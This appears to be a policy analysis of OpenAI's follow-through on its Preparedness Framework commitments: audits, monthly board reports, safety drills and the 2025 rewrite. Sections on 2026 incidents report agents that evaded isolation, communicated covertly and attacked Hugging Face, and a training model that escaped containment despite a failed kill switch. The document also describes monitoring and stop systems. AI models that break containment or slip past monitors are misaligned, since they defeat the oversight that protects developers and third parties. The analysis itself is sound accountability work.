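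The program goes much further toward the 2023 promise than anything OpenAI is known to have arranged under the beta framework. Outsiders will examine OpenAI's internal tests, records and claims, and three of the four groups plan to publish reports or findings as well as give private advice. But the first phase concentrates on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use. None of the four groups is assigned to check OpenAI's reported scores for biological or cyber abilities, which were central to the scorecard that auditors were supposed to verify.

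The first public dispute came within three weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". The article also reported concern at Nightingale that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to do so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work "an essential part of this pilot". The contract terms OpenAI had published a year earlier made the conditions of an outside assessment confidential.

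## Monthly reports, the board and visibility inside the company

Under the beta framework, the Preparedness team was to send a monthly report on OpenAI's evidence about risk to both the chief executive and the board.

### The promised route

The team was to write a monthly report combining its test results, misuse monitoring, search for new risks and forecasts, along with any protective steps it proposed. It would send the report to the SAG, leadership and the board.

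A report could also contain a "case", meaning a proposal for a specific change, such as a higher risk rating for a model. OpenAI set out a longer route for these:

1. The Preparedness team submits the case with its evidence.
2. The SAG assesses the merits.
3. The SAG chair forwards the case to leadership with a draft of possible next steps and the reasons for them. The board and the Preparedness team get copies.
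4. Leadership decides, and oversees any safety measures.
5. The board can let the decision stand, reverse it or order a different course.

The board would therefore see the evidence in the monthly report and again when the chair forwarded a case, without depending on the chief executive to pass it on. OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Cyber Daily, described a slightly different route, in which the SAG would review all reports and "send them concurrently to leadership and the board of directors". The full framework added that the board would receive appropriate documentation "without needing to proactively ask".

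The previous board had fired Altman a month earlier for not being candid. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, later testified that they "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Directors who hear about safety only from the chief executive can't easily tell what he has left out. A copy of the testers' own report was useful because the board could compare it with his account.

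The clause on frequency is the weak point, because the SAG chair, leadership or the board could each change the schedule alone. The chief executive could have cut the board's reports to four a year without getting the board's agreement or giving a reason. The board could have restored the schedule. The clause covers only how often the reports arrive, so nobody could have used it to stop them altogether.

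### What OpenAI has said about the reports

OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that the Preparedness team sent monthly reports, and it has not announced a change in their frequency. The closest evidence concerns the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, after at least four monthly reports had come due. The committee would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's processes and safeguards. It was not independent at first. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in his newsletter, Obsolete, that the original members included Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions the board was supposed to review, and Mądry, the head of the team that was supposed to write the reports.

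OpenAI reorganized the committee that September, and Altman was no longer a member. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair of the committee, which would become independent. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

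The announcement is also OpenAI's fullest account of what the directors received. OpenAI said that leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. It said the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, and that both would "continue to receive regular reports" on technical assessments of current and future models and on monitoring after release. The committee would also have regular contact with safety and security staff, and the board would get periodic briefings.

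Some of this fits the 2023 promise well. The board was to get the reports directly, not only through the committee. "Continue" implies that reports were already arriving, and "future models" suggests that they covered more than finished products. "Regular" could mean monthly, since OpenAI used "regular reports" in the beta's introduction for what it later specified as a monthly report. But the company didn't say how often the reports came, who wrote them, or whether directors had received any before the committee existed.

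### What senators asked and witnesses said

Five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024, asking among other things how OpenAI was "internally evaluating its progress" on its public safety commitments. A monthly report to the board would have been an obvious thing to mention in reply, but none of the twelve numbered questions was about such reports. The senators asked about computing power for safety research, restrictive employment agreements, cybersecurity and outside testing.

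Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered nine days later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he repeated a promise to devote 20% of the company's computing resources to safety research and cited the review the SSC was then conducting. Bloomberg's account doesn't mention monthly reports, but that proves little because nobody had asked about them.

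Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The trial produced better evidence because the witnesses were under oath. Kolter testified on 12 May that the SSC had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said its requests for more information had delayed models many other times, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quoted this testimony in its September report.

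Kolter's account is good evidence that safety information reached the committee before releases and that its members acted on it. But he was describing the review of particular models, and the quoted passage has no dates, so some or all of the delays may have happened after the beta period.

Other testimony bears less directly on the reports. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, was concerned that the directors who joined after the crisis of November 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. If she was right, the new directors might have struggled to challenge a technical report, but they could still have received one. Musk's lawyers also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired as an expert,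 said a board could not accept such conduct. He assumed that the lawyers' account was true, and the release came before the beta framework.

The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). None of this testimony shows whether the monthly reports existed.

### Who was left to write them

The Preparedness team changed leaders twice while the beta was in force, both times without a public announcement from the company. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. In April 2025 Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had left the role three weeks earlier and was now an intern on a healthcare team.

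A spokesperson told Lovely that OpenAI had recently put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group" and that several teams now shared the preparedness work. The changes make it harder to say who was responsible for the last few reports, but they don't show that the team missed one, because a deputy can write a report while a post is vacant. The changes may also have reduced the reports' influence. A former senior employee told Lovely that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

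The promise of monthly reports is **unverifiable** for the beta period. OpenAI's statements make it likely that directors received some written safety assessments by September 2024, but not that the assessments came every month or directly from the Preparedness team. Confidential board papers seldom leave a public trace, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence of a lapse. OpenAI could resolve most of the doubt by publishing the dates on which it sent the reports, without revealing their contents.

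### What staff could see

OpenAI also promised that its preparedness reports and decisions would be "documented and visible to the BoD and within OpenAI", with redactions where it restricted access to research. This would have let employees outside the safety teams notice if, say, leadership overruled the SAG.

The only direct evidence comes from a former employee who wrote to Lovely that "details about safety procedures were very siloed" even for people working at the company. They had never been able to work out what OpenAI had promised, whether it had followed through, or who was responsible.

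The remark is damaging because the visibility clause was supposed to prevent this sort of confusion, but it is one anonymous recollection. Lovely did not say when the person worked at OpenAI or in what job, so the remark may describe the period before the beta. Any employee could read the framework's promises on OpenAI's website. The person may have been thinking of the company's many other commitments, or may never have looked for the reports. It is also possible that employees were allowed to read the reports but few knew where to find them.

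In the replies Lovely printed, the spokesperson discussed the reorganization and defended OpenAI's safety practices as "really rigorous", but did not address the remark. If every employee could open the SAG's decisions on an internal page, the spokesperson could easily have said so. It isn't clear that Lovely put the remark to the company, though, so the lack of a rebuttal is only weak evidence that no such page existed.

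Whether OpenAI kept its promise of internal visibility is therefore also **unverifiable** for the beta period, although the little evidence available suggests it did not. Testimony from several employees in different teams would be enough to change that verdict, since a document visible across the company should have had many readers.

### Whether the advisory group rotated

The beta promised that SAG membership would rotate yearly, but said only that the chair's role was "expected to rotate". OpenAI has not published a list of members, so outsiders can't compare one year's group with the next.

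On 15 April 2025 the spokesperson told Lovely that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had been leading the SAG for two months. OpenAI had not announced the appointment. The SAG was already deciding ratings in January, when the company released o3-mini, so someone else presumably chaired it before Agarwal.

The spokesperson described a rotating leadership with one-year terms, meant to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". That phrase comes from the framework, so OpenAI was still using the rule to explain its arrangements, but we can't infer from a new chair whether the other seats changed hands.

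Lovely presented the unannounced change as part of a wider lack of openness about who was in charge of safety. The complaint is reasonable, because the group makes, in the spokesperson's words, "all of the evaluation calls" about which safety measures are necessary. But OpenAI never promised to name the members or announce changes, so it did not break a promise. Whether the members rotated yearly is **unverifiable**, though the chair probably did rotate.

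### What version 2 changed

In version 2, OpenAI tied its reports to "covered deployments". These include releasing a frontier model, deploying a major new agent for staff use only, and significantly changing how people can use an existing model.

| | Beta framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When a report is due | Every month, unless someone adjusts the schedule | Before each covered deployment |
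| Who is named as receiving it | SAG, leadership and the board | SAG |
| What the board gets | Documentation "without needing to proactively ask", and the right to require more | "Visibility into processes" for the SSC, and the right to require reports |
| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | On request, a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation |
| SAG membership | Rotates yearly, with reappointment possible | One-year terms, with reappointment possible |

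The monthly report counts as **dropped** from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI did not mention this in the change log. The company also deleted the assurance that directors would get documents without asking. The SSC can still demand whatever it wants, and the board can still reverse a decision, but directors can't demand something they don't know exists.

OpenAI still has to document the SAG's work, but staff no longer have a general right to see it. Employees can get a summary of the SAG's recommendations on request, with limits for highly sensitive information, but OpenAI does not promise that the summary will include leadership's decisions. An employee who suspected that leadership had ignored the SAG's advice might have to work that out from the launch itself or use the company's channel for raising concerns.

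The promise to rotate the SAG's members remained almost unchanged. The new wording, "one year terms", is slightly weaker than "will rotate" because a member can serve consecutive terms.

### Oversight between launches

OpenAI had a sensible reason to connect reports to deployments. A report for a particular launch should contain the evidence needed for that decision, while a monthly report might be three weeks out of date. The dates of the seven releases with published ratings show how monthly and per-deployment reports would have compared during the beta period.

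| Period | Monthly reports due | Releases with published ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 to 12 May 2024 | 4 | 0 |
| 13 May to 11 September 2024 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 September 2024 to 22 January 2025 | 5 | 2 |
| 23 January to 15 April 2025 | 2 | 4 |

Launch-based reporting would have produced more reports than monthly reporting in early 2025. In the first five months of the beta, it might have produced none, even though OpenAI was training and testing GPT-4o then. Internal agents and changes to existing models could have added a few. Launches have since become more frequent, which shortens the gaps between reports.

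Launch reports also have a narrower purpose, which is to help the SAG decide whether a given model is safe enough to deploy, at a time when the company is eager to release it. A monthly report could show a trend that no single launch would reveal, such as growing misuse of an old model or a new prompting technique that made every model more dangerous. Version 2 has partial substitutes for monthly reports. The SAG can recommend longer-term changes, OpenAI can test a model during development if its forecasts justify it, and the urgent procedure remains.

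The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 shows what can happen before a launch. Not For Private Gain describes how OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, began communicating through an improvised message board on 12 May. Staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI resumed the tests three days later and disclosed the attack on 21 July. At least two monthly reports would have been due in those ten weeks.

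Those reports might not have helped. One team noticed the messages in May but did not understand their significance, and the Preparedness team could not have reported messages it had not heard about. Even if it had reported them, a director would have needed to see more danger in the evidence than the staff who had dismissed it. But regular reports would at least have given the board a chance to ask questions. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures to contain the models.

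Regular reports would also have left a dated record. Greg Casar, a Democratic US representative, asked OpenAI how it had classified the models under the framework, "at what level, on what date, by whom". In a follow-up letter in September, he listed this among the questions the company had not answered. Under the beta, the monthly reports were to include the latest ratings, so they should have contained the answer.

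The SSC now has to find out for itself what is happening between launches, and it may not be equipped to do so. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has any staff of its own. Since OpenAI's restructuring in late 2025, the SSC has been a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. Kolter may now attend all meetings of the company's own board and see the information it receives about safety decisions (Fortune, 2025), but this access helps only if someone tells that board what is happening between launches.

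It is also less clear who would compile an overall picture of the risks. Both sides in the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026 agree that separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks. The company told Constantin that these leaders report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Jain could combine their findings into a monthly report for the directors, but version 2 does not require one.

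## Safety drills

OpenAI's chief executive and board could learn of a danger from a monthly report, but in an emergency somebody also has to decide quickly what to do. In the beta framework, OpenAI promised to rehearse such decisions in safety drills.

### What the drills were for

OpenAI wanted staff to practice "default" responses to foreseeable emergencies and to test whether those responses would hold up under commercial and cultural pressure inside the company.

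A default response is a decision made in advance. Suppose a training run must stop whenever an alert indicates that the model has reached the internet, unless someone can quickly show that the alert is wrong. An engineer who gets this alert at three in the morning can stop the run immediately. Without the rule, the engineer has to persuade colleagues who may be asleep and who will lose days of work if they agree.

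In its passage on business and culture, the Preparedness Framework concedes that OpenAI staff might know the right response and still not carry it out, because a launch was close or nobody wanted to contradict a senior colleague. Such an admission is unusual in a company policy. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI invited staff to GPT-4o's launch party before testing began. If that is right, a tester who then found a serious problem would have been under this kind of pressure.

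The beta framework included a fast-track procedure in which the SAG chair would coordinate an immediate response with leadership. This left some questions open, such as who would act if the chief executive was unreachable and whether anyone could halt a training run while waiting for an answer. People tend to notice such gaps when they try to follow a procedure, so it is worth practicing before an emergency.

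The SAG "will call for" drills, but leadership makes the final decision on them, as it does for audits. On a very literal reading, OpenAI could keep the promise even if the SAG called for a drill every year and the chief executive refused every time. That would make the clause pointless, because staff would get no practice. The board could overrule a refusal, but only if it knew about it.

### From tabletop exercise to live simulation

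The simplest kind of drill is a tabletop exercise. The people who would handle an emergency sit in a room while a facilitator describes a scenario and adds new facts as they discuss it. For OpenAI, it might go like this:

1. Two days before a launch, a tester finds a prompting technique that makes the new model far better at hacking. The group has to decide whom to tell first.
2. The facilitator announces that the chief executive is on a long flight. Someone has to establish who can decide in his place.
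3. A competitor releases a similar model that afternoon, and the head of sales asks whether the finding is certain enough to justify a delay.
4. A journalist calls about a rumor. The group has an hour to agree on what OpenAI will do and say.

An exercise like this takes an afternoon and needs no special equipment. It can show that two people each thought the other had the authority to stop the launch, but not whether the pager works or whether the engineers can withdraw a model as quickly as they estimate.

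A live simulation tests those things too. Staff receive a realistic alert, perhaps without warning, and use the real tools to contact each other and shut down a test copy of the system. This costs more and can disrupt normal work, so organizations often begin with tabletop exercises and run live ones once the plan seems sound.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has strict rules for emergency drills. Each nuclear plant must exercise its emergency plan every two years and hold a formal critique afterwards. The operator must correct any weaknesses identified and vary the scenarios so that staff can't rely on memorized answers. OpenAI's clause required no critique or corrections. It also didn't specify the kind of drill, so one serious tabletop exercise in 2024 would have been enough to keep the promise for the first year.

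### What OpenAI said when asked

There is no public record of a safety drill at OpenAI during the beta period, even in the update the company sent governments seven weeks after the first drill was due.

The best evidence comes from the mid-2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute. One question asked which elements of an emergency response capability each company had put in place, and told it to tick all that applied. The options were:

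- a tested ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours;
- a tested ability to tighten safeguards or restrict features worldwide;
- "at least one full live emergency response drill/simulation in the past 12 months";
- a formal plan for AI safety incidents, with a named commander and a duty roster covering day and night;
- a 24-hour line of communication with relevant government agencies.

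Companies could also choose "None of the above" or "Other". OpenAI chose "Other" and wrote a long answer. It said it could quickly roll back models or restrict what they do, and that it had formal response plans for key areas of its operations, with escalation thresholds and staff on call. It said it was still "improving and iterating" on protocols specifically for AI safety incidents. The answer does not mention a drill, simulation or exercise.

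As proof that its rollback mechanism worked, OpenAI cited the real case of a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The rollback is a poor substitute for a drill, although it is better evidence than a rehearsal that the technical mechanism works, and it shows that OpenAI was willing to reverse a product decision in public. The company had days to consider a problem that users could see for themselves, whereas the beta was meant for emergencies that might leave no time for discussion. The update also came ten days after OpenAI had replaced the beta, so the rollback couldn't count toward the beta promise in any case.

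The unticked box is weak evidence that OpenAI held no drills. The option covered only a "full live" drill, so a company that had held only tabletop exercises would have been right to leave it blank, even though such exercises would have satisfied the beta. OpenAI also evidently preferred to answer in its own words, since it ticked none of the specific options, not even the one on rollbacks, which its own description seems to meet at least in part.

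Of the other two respondents, Zhipu AI claimed every listed capability except the drill, and xAI claimed only the two technical ones. A live drill was apparently a demanding standard for the industry in 2025, or at least companies were reluctant to claim one they hadn't run.

The written answer is therefore more informative than the box. OpenAI could write as much as it wanted, and it described playbooks, on-call rotations and lessons learned. If it had held a tabletop exercise in the past year, this was the obvious place to say so. Those 12 months began around June 2024 and covered most of the beta period. A drill in the first half of 2024 would have fallen outside them, though OpenAI could still have mentioned it.

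### How likely a secret drill is

A rough calculation shows how much this silence should change our view. Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, we think there is a 50% chance that OpenAI held a drill during the beta period. If it did, suppose there is a 20% chance that it would never have mentioned the drill publicly. If it did not, suppose there is a 97% chance of no mention, rather than 100%, because someone might loosely call an ordinary meeting a drill.

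If 1,000 companies were in this position and 500 of them held a drill, 100 of those 500 would say nothing about it, and so would 485 of the 500 that didn't hold one. We know only that OpenAI is one of the 585 silent companies, so the probability that it held a drill is 100/585, or about 17%.

The inputs are guesses, so it's worth seeing how much depends on them. The table keeps the 97% and changes the other two.

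| Chance of a drill before looking | 5% chance of silence if held | 20% chance of silence if held | 50% chance of silence if held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 34% |
| 80% | 17% | 45% | 67% |

Someone who already trusted OpenAI, and who thinks companies usually keep their exercises private, can still believe that a drill probably took place. Both views have some merit, since a tabletop exercise takes so little effort that it would be strange to promise one and not hold it, and a drill that went badly would be embarrassing to discuss.

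But 50% seems too high for the chance that OpenAI would have stayed silent about a drill it had held. It could have reported the drill without revealing the scenario or the result, and the survey asked it directly about emergency response.

The omissions also may not be independent evidence. If OpenAI had a general policy of not discussing drills, every document would leave them out for the same reason, and the fourth omission would add hardly any evidence to the first. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the 20% by itself for each document that doesn't mention a drill, which would soon push the probability below 1%.

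On balance, the drill promise **lapsed** during the beta period. This verdict is less certain than the one on audits, because an audit involves outsiders who might talk about it, while OpenAI could run a drill without anyone outside knowing. OpenAI could overturn the verdict by giving the date of a single drill.

### The reason OpenAI gave for stopping

OpenAI announced that it was ending the drills, but made no such announcement about the monthly reports. In the change log of version 2, OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize safety drills" because it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they worked.

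"Deprioritize" understates the change. Under Version 2, drills have no schedule and nobody is responsible for calling them, so the promise counts as **dropped** from 15 April 2025. The word is at most a hint that OpenAI had held drills before then, since a company can also deprioritize a plan it never carried out. The change log includes nothing about lessons from past drills.

The case for red-teaming is strong but limited. Safeguards change with every model, and attackers keep finding new ways around them, so a yearly exercise would soon be out of date. If OpenAI had to choose, constantly attacking its own safeguards would probably prevent more harm than a short yearly role-play.

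Red teaming and safety drills test different things. A red team tries to get a dangerous answer out of a model or to slip past a monitor, and reports a success rate or a list of weaknesses. A drill starts after the safeguard has failed and tests whether the right people find out, agree on who decides, and act in time.

Some of the checks in version 2 involve people. OpenAI's examples include the speed and past performance of the human teams that monitor for misuse, and the time it takes to fix a newly discovered way around a model's refusals. These are useful measures of specialists' routine work and overlap a little with what a drill would measure, but they would not show whether an executive would stop a profitable launch on incomplete evidence.

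OpenAI also kept the fast-track procedure in version 2, nearly word for word, so it still expected that an emergency might require an urgent decision by the SAG chair and leadership. However, it no longer promised that they would practice making one.

The timing of OpenAI's decision is also odd. In the introduction to version 2, OpenAI said its models had so far been safe to deploy in the areas it tracked because of their own limits, but that this would soon change. It said that relying on safeguards instead would require "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". If so, the drills might have been a low priority in 2024, when the models could not yet do much damage, but they were about to become more useful when OpenAI dropped them.

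### The incident response plan

OpenAI continued to plan for emergencies after it dropped the drills. By May 2026 it had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The plan is not public, but OpenAI summarized it in its Frontier Governance Framework.

OpenAI says it can learn of an incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, judge its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams contain the problem and look for its root cause. Lawyers and others work out whether OpenAI has to report it to the authorities. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents.

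This is a clear advance on mid-2025, when OpenAI described its protocols for AI safety incidents as work in progress. It also provides some of what the drills were meant to produce, since people with a written procedure know what to do by default.

The summary does not mention rehearsals. The closest provision is a review after a real incident, which OpenAI "may" conduct "if needed". The full plan could contain a schedule of exercises that OpenAI left out of the summary, though one sentence would have been enough to mention it.

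### A real emergency in 2026

Within weeks, OpenAI faced the kind of emergency the beta was meant to address, the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, states that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face and that the tests ran with reduced safeguards to reveal the full cyber risk.

The scenario was foreseeable, since the 2023 beta's definition of critical cyber risk already mentioned attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure. Version 2 went further, warning that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. A drill facilitator could have taken the scenario directly from that warning.

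The most useful moment to study for drills is 27 June, when staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop. They had part of the evidence more than three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack, but they had no rule requiring them to stop when in doubt.

It's impossible to know whether a drill would have changed their minds, since people who have rehearsed one scenario can still fail to recognize a different one. But the activity had already attracted suspicion by then, and they had to decide whether to halt the work, which is the kind of decision people can practice in a drill.

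Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its August account. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, even after the two-week training pause. OpenAI said the stricter security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

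This is evidence about the pressures of business. OpenAI accepted a large loss of research time, but this was after another company had been hacked, when continuing as before would have been hard to defend. The drills were supposed to test whether staff would accept such a loss earlier, in response to a warning that might be false.

OpenAI also acknowledged in its August account that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It has since widened the coverage, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A permanent demand of that size will give someone a reason to argue for less monitoring in a year with few incidents.

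### The new default response

The new rules include a default response much like the one the beta's drills were meant to develop. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, the staff who advised against stopping on 27 June would have needed proof that the activity was harmless. OpenAI arrived at the rule through a real incident that also harmed another company.

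On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and was introducing a new process for reporting them internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Four days later, a research model still in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

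That response looks much better than the one in June, because the monitors raised the alarm and OpenAI stopped work for 11 days. People learn from real emergencies. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. A live drill that included the switch might have exposed the fault beforehand, but a purely technical test might have done so too.

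In November, OpenAI presented a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system connects every research workload in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

Combining this with the August rules gives a rough timetable for a serious alert, assuming that those rules still applied in November.

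| Step | Who or what acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert after the monitoring system picks up something worrying | Automated investigators | About 30 minutes |
| Decide whether it is a false alarm | Safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes |
| Stop the model | Control Room | 35 seconds |

Stopping the model now takes about 1% of the roughly one hour allowed for the whole sequence. Half of that hour is for people to read the evidence, possibly at night, and decide whether to halt a very expensive run. Faster software won't help much if they hesitate, so practice would be most valuable at this step.

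Other measures from 2026 are mainly technical. In August OpenAI said it was investing in automated tests that would continuously attack the boundaries of its research environment, the approach it had promised in the change log. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI had also concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

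OpenAI has meanwhile begun to compare itself with industries that routinely rehearse emergencies. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, names aviation and nuclear power as fields whose rigor OpenAI would like to approach in documenting risk.

### "Preparedness exercises"

The clearest sign that OpenAI now rehearses anything is a statement by a company spokesperson in October 2026. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports the spokesperson as saying that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams talk through situations that might arise. This sounds like a tabletop exercise, which could well have counted as a safety drill under the 2023 beta framework.

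Curi was reporting on how AI executives were preparing for the public and political backlash after a catastrophe, and found that their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The exercises the spokesperson described may therefore have been about what to tell Congress rather than whether to shut down a model. The spokesperson did not say which scenarios the teams had worked through, how often they met, or whether the people with the power to stop a launch took part.

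The statement also gives no dates, so it doesn't show that OpenAI held a drill in 2024. If anything, it makes a secret drill slightly less likely, because it shows that OpenAI is willing to mention its exercises in general terms when asked about emergencies, and the Future of Life Institute had asked in 2025.

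## What the 2025 rewrite declared, left out and added

OpenAI included a twelve-item change log in an appendix to version 2, and the tenth item is the end of the safety drills. To find out what happened to the other promises, a reader has to compare the two versions.

### How to compare the two texts

Version 2 has a new structure as well as new wording, so software that highlights edits would mark almost everything as changed. A slower method works better:

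1. Split the old text into single duties. For each one, note who owes it, what they owe, when, and to whom.
2. Look in the new text for a clause that does the same job, whatever its name.
3. Compare the verbs and the conditions. "Will" and "may opt to" are far apart even when the activity is the same.
4. Open the change log only now, and check each difference against it. People who start with the log tend to look only for the changes it mentions.
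5. Go through the new text again for duties that had no counterpart in the old one.

A keyword search can't replace the second step. The word "audit" still appears in version 2, but it refers to audits of OpenAI's computer security, not checks of its test results. The word "scorecard" is gone, but the new Capabilities Reports serve part of the scorecard's purpose.

The method also turns up small deletions that are easy to miss. In the beta, OpenAI promised that leadership would consult the board before appointing the SAG's members and chair. In version 2, leadership still appoints them, but OpenAI no longer promises to consult the board. Version 2 also doesn't name the Preparedness team, which was responsible for most of the eleven promises.

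| No. | Promise in the beta | In version 2 | Declared in the change log? | Nearest item in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scorecard | Removed | In part | 2, 8 and 9 |
| 2 | Repeated testing | Weakened, with the compute trigger removed | No | 6 |
| 3 | Testing of fine-tuned versions | Removed, except as an example for models with released weights | No | 6 |
| 4 | Search for unknown risks | Removed | No | 5 |
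| 5 | Forecasting | Weakened | No | None |
| 6 | Monthly report | Removed | No | 12 |
| 7 | Internal visibility | Weakened | No | 12 |
| 8 | Rotation of the SAG | Carried over, slightly looser | No | None |
| 9 | Independent audits | Removed | No | None |
| 10 | External access | Weakened | No | None |
| 11 | Safety drills | Removed | Yes | 10 |

OpenAI weakened or removed ten promises, not counting the SAG's rotation, which barely changed. It declared one of those changes in full and another, the end of the scorecard, in part. It announced that it was dropping the "low" and "medium" ratings and repeated tests on models with safety measures, but not that it was dropping the scorecard itself. OpenAI did not mention monthly reports, audits of results, effective compute, fine-tuning or unknown unknowns in the log.

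Some of the items closest to the dropped commitments could mislead readers. The rewrite removed the duty to test fine-tuned versions from the passage on drawing out a model's abilities. In item 6, OpenAI says it will "provide more detail" on that process and "consider a range of techniques", which sounds like an expansion. The board also lost its monthly report, but a reader would not guess this from item 12, which begins "Clarify the governance process". Four of the twelve items begin with "clarify".

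OpenAI's announcement of the rewrite, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the changes as "targeted improvements". It mentioned the scorecard only in brackets, as the old name of the Capabilities Reports. It did not mention the drills, whose removal was the only one OpenAI fully declared, on page 14 of the framework.

### Was this a quiet reduction?

Mowshowitz noticed the gaps at the time and warned in his review of the rewrite, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog." Adler complained that OpenAI was "quietly reducing" its commitments, referring to one of the missing items, the testing of fine-tuned models.

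Most of the other critics in Goldman and Kahn's article were reacting to changes that OpenAI had announced. Several objected to the removal of persuasion (item 4). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, attacked the new rule that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards (item 11). He took it as a sign that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Nobody in the article mentioned audits or monthly reports. When journalists and experts have a day to react, a change log can shape the debate because it is the quickest thing to read.

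OpenAI has a reasonable defense. It introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it never claimed the list was complete. It published version 2 in full, and anyone can still read the beta, for example in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an unofficial copy in an online policy archive. A rewrite of this size involves hundreds of small changes, and a log of them all would be unreadable.

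OpenAI's list of what counted as key includes the yearly drills but not the audits or the board's monthly report. It is hard to think of a standard of importance that would justify that selection.

There may be an innocent explanation. People who rewrite a document remember their additions better than their omissions, and they might not regard dropping a practice as a change if it had never started. But OpenAI explained its deletion of the low and medium levels by writing that they "were not operationally involved" in its work. It could have written the same about audits. That would have revealed that no audits had taken place, which is perhaps a reason for a company not to write it, though there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

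OpenAI has kept a fuller change log elsewhere. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with dated entries for each revision, including one that corrects wrong test scores. Recording a few edits to a finished document is much easier than accounting for a complete rewrite, but saying what happened to the eleven numbered promises would not have taken much more space than listing the twelve "key changes".

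The word "quietly" therefore seems fair for the changes to the audits, the monthly report, the compute trigger, the tests of fine-tuned models and the search for unknown risks, though a quiet change can still be good. It is unfair for the drills and for persuasion.

### Critics who preferred the new text

Several critics of the rewrite nonetheless welcomed it. Adler said the update was probably a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required". Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought OpenAI now had a clearer idea of how tests and safety measures fit together. He was especially glad that it had addressed the danger that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, could pose inside the company before any customer uses it. He called it very frustrating that the beta had dealt with misalignment in a single sentence.

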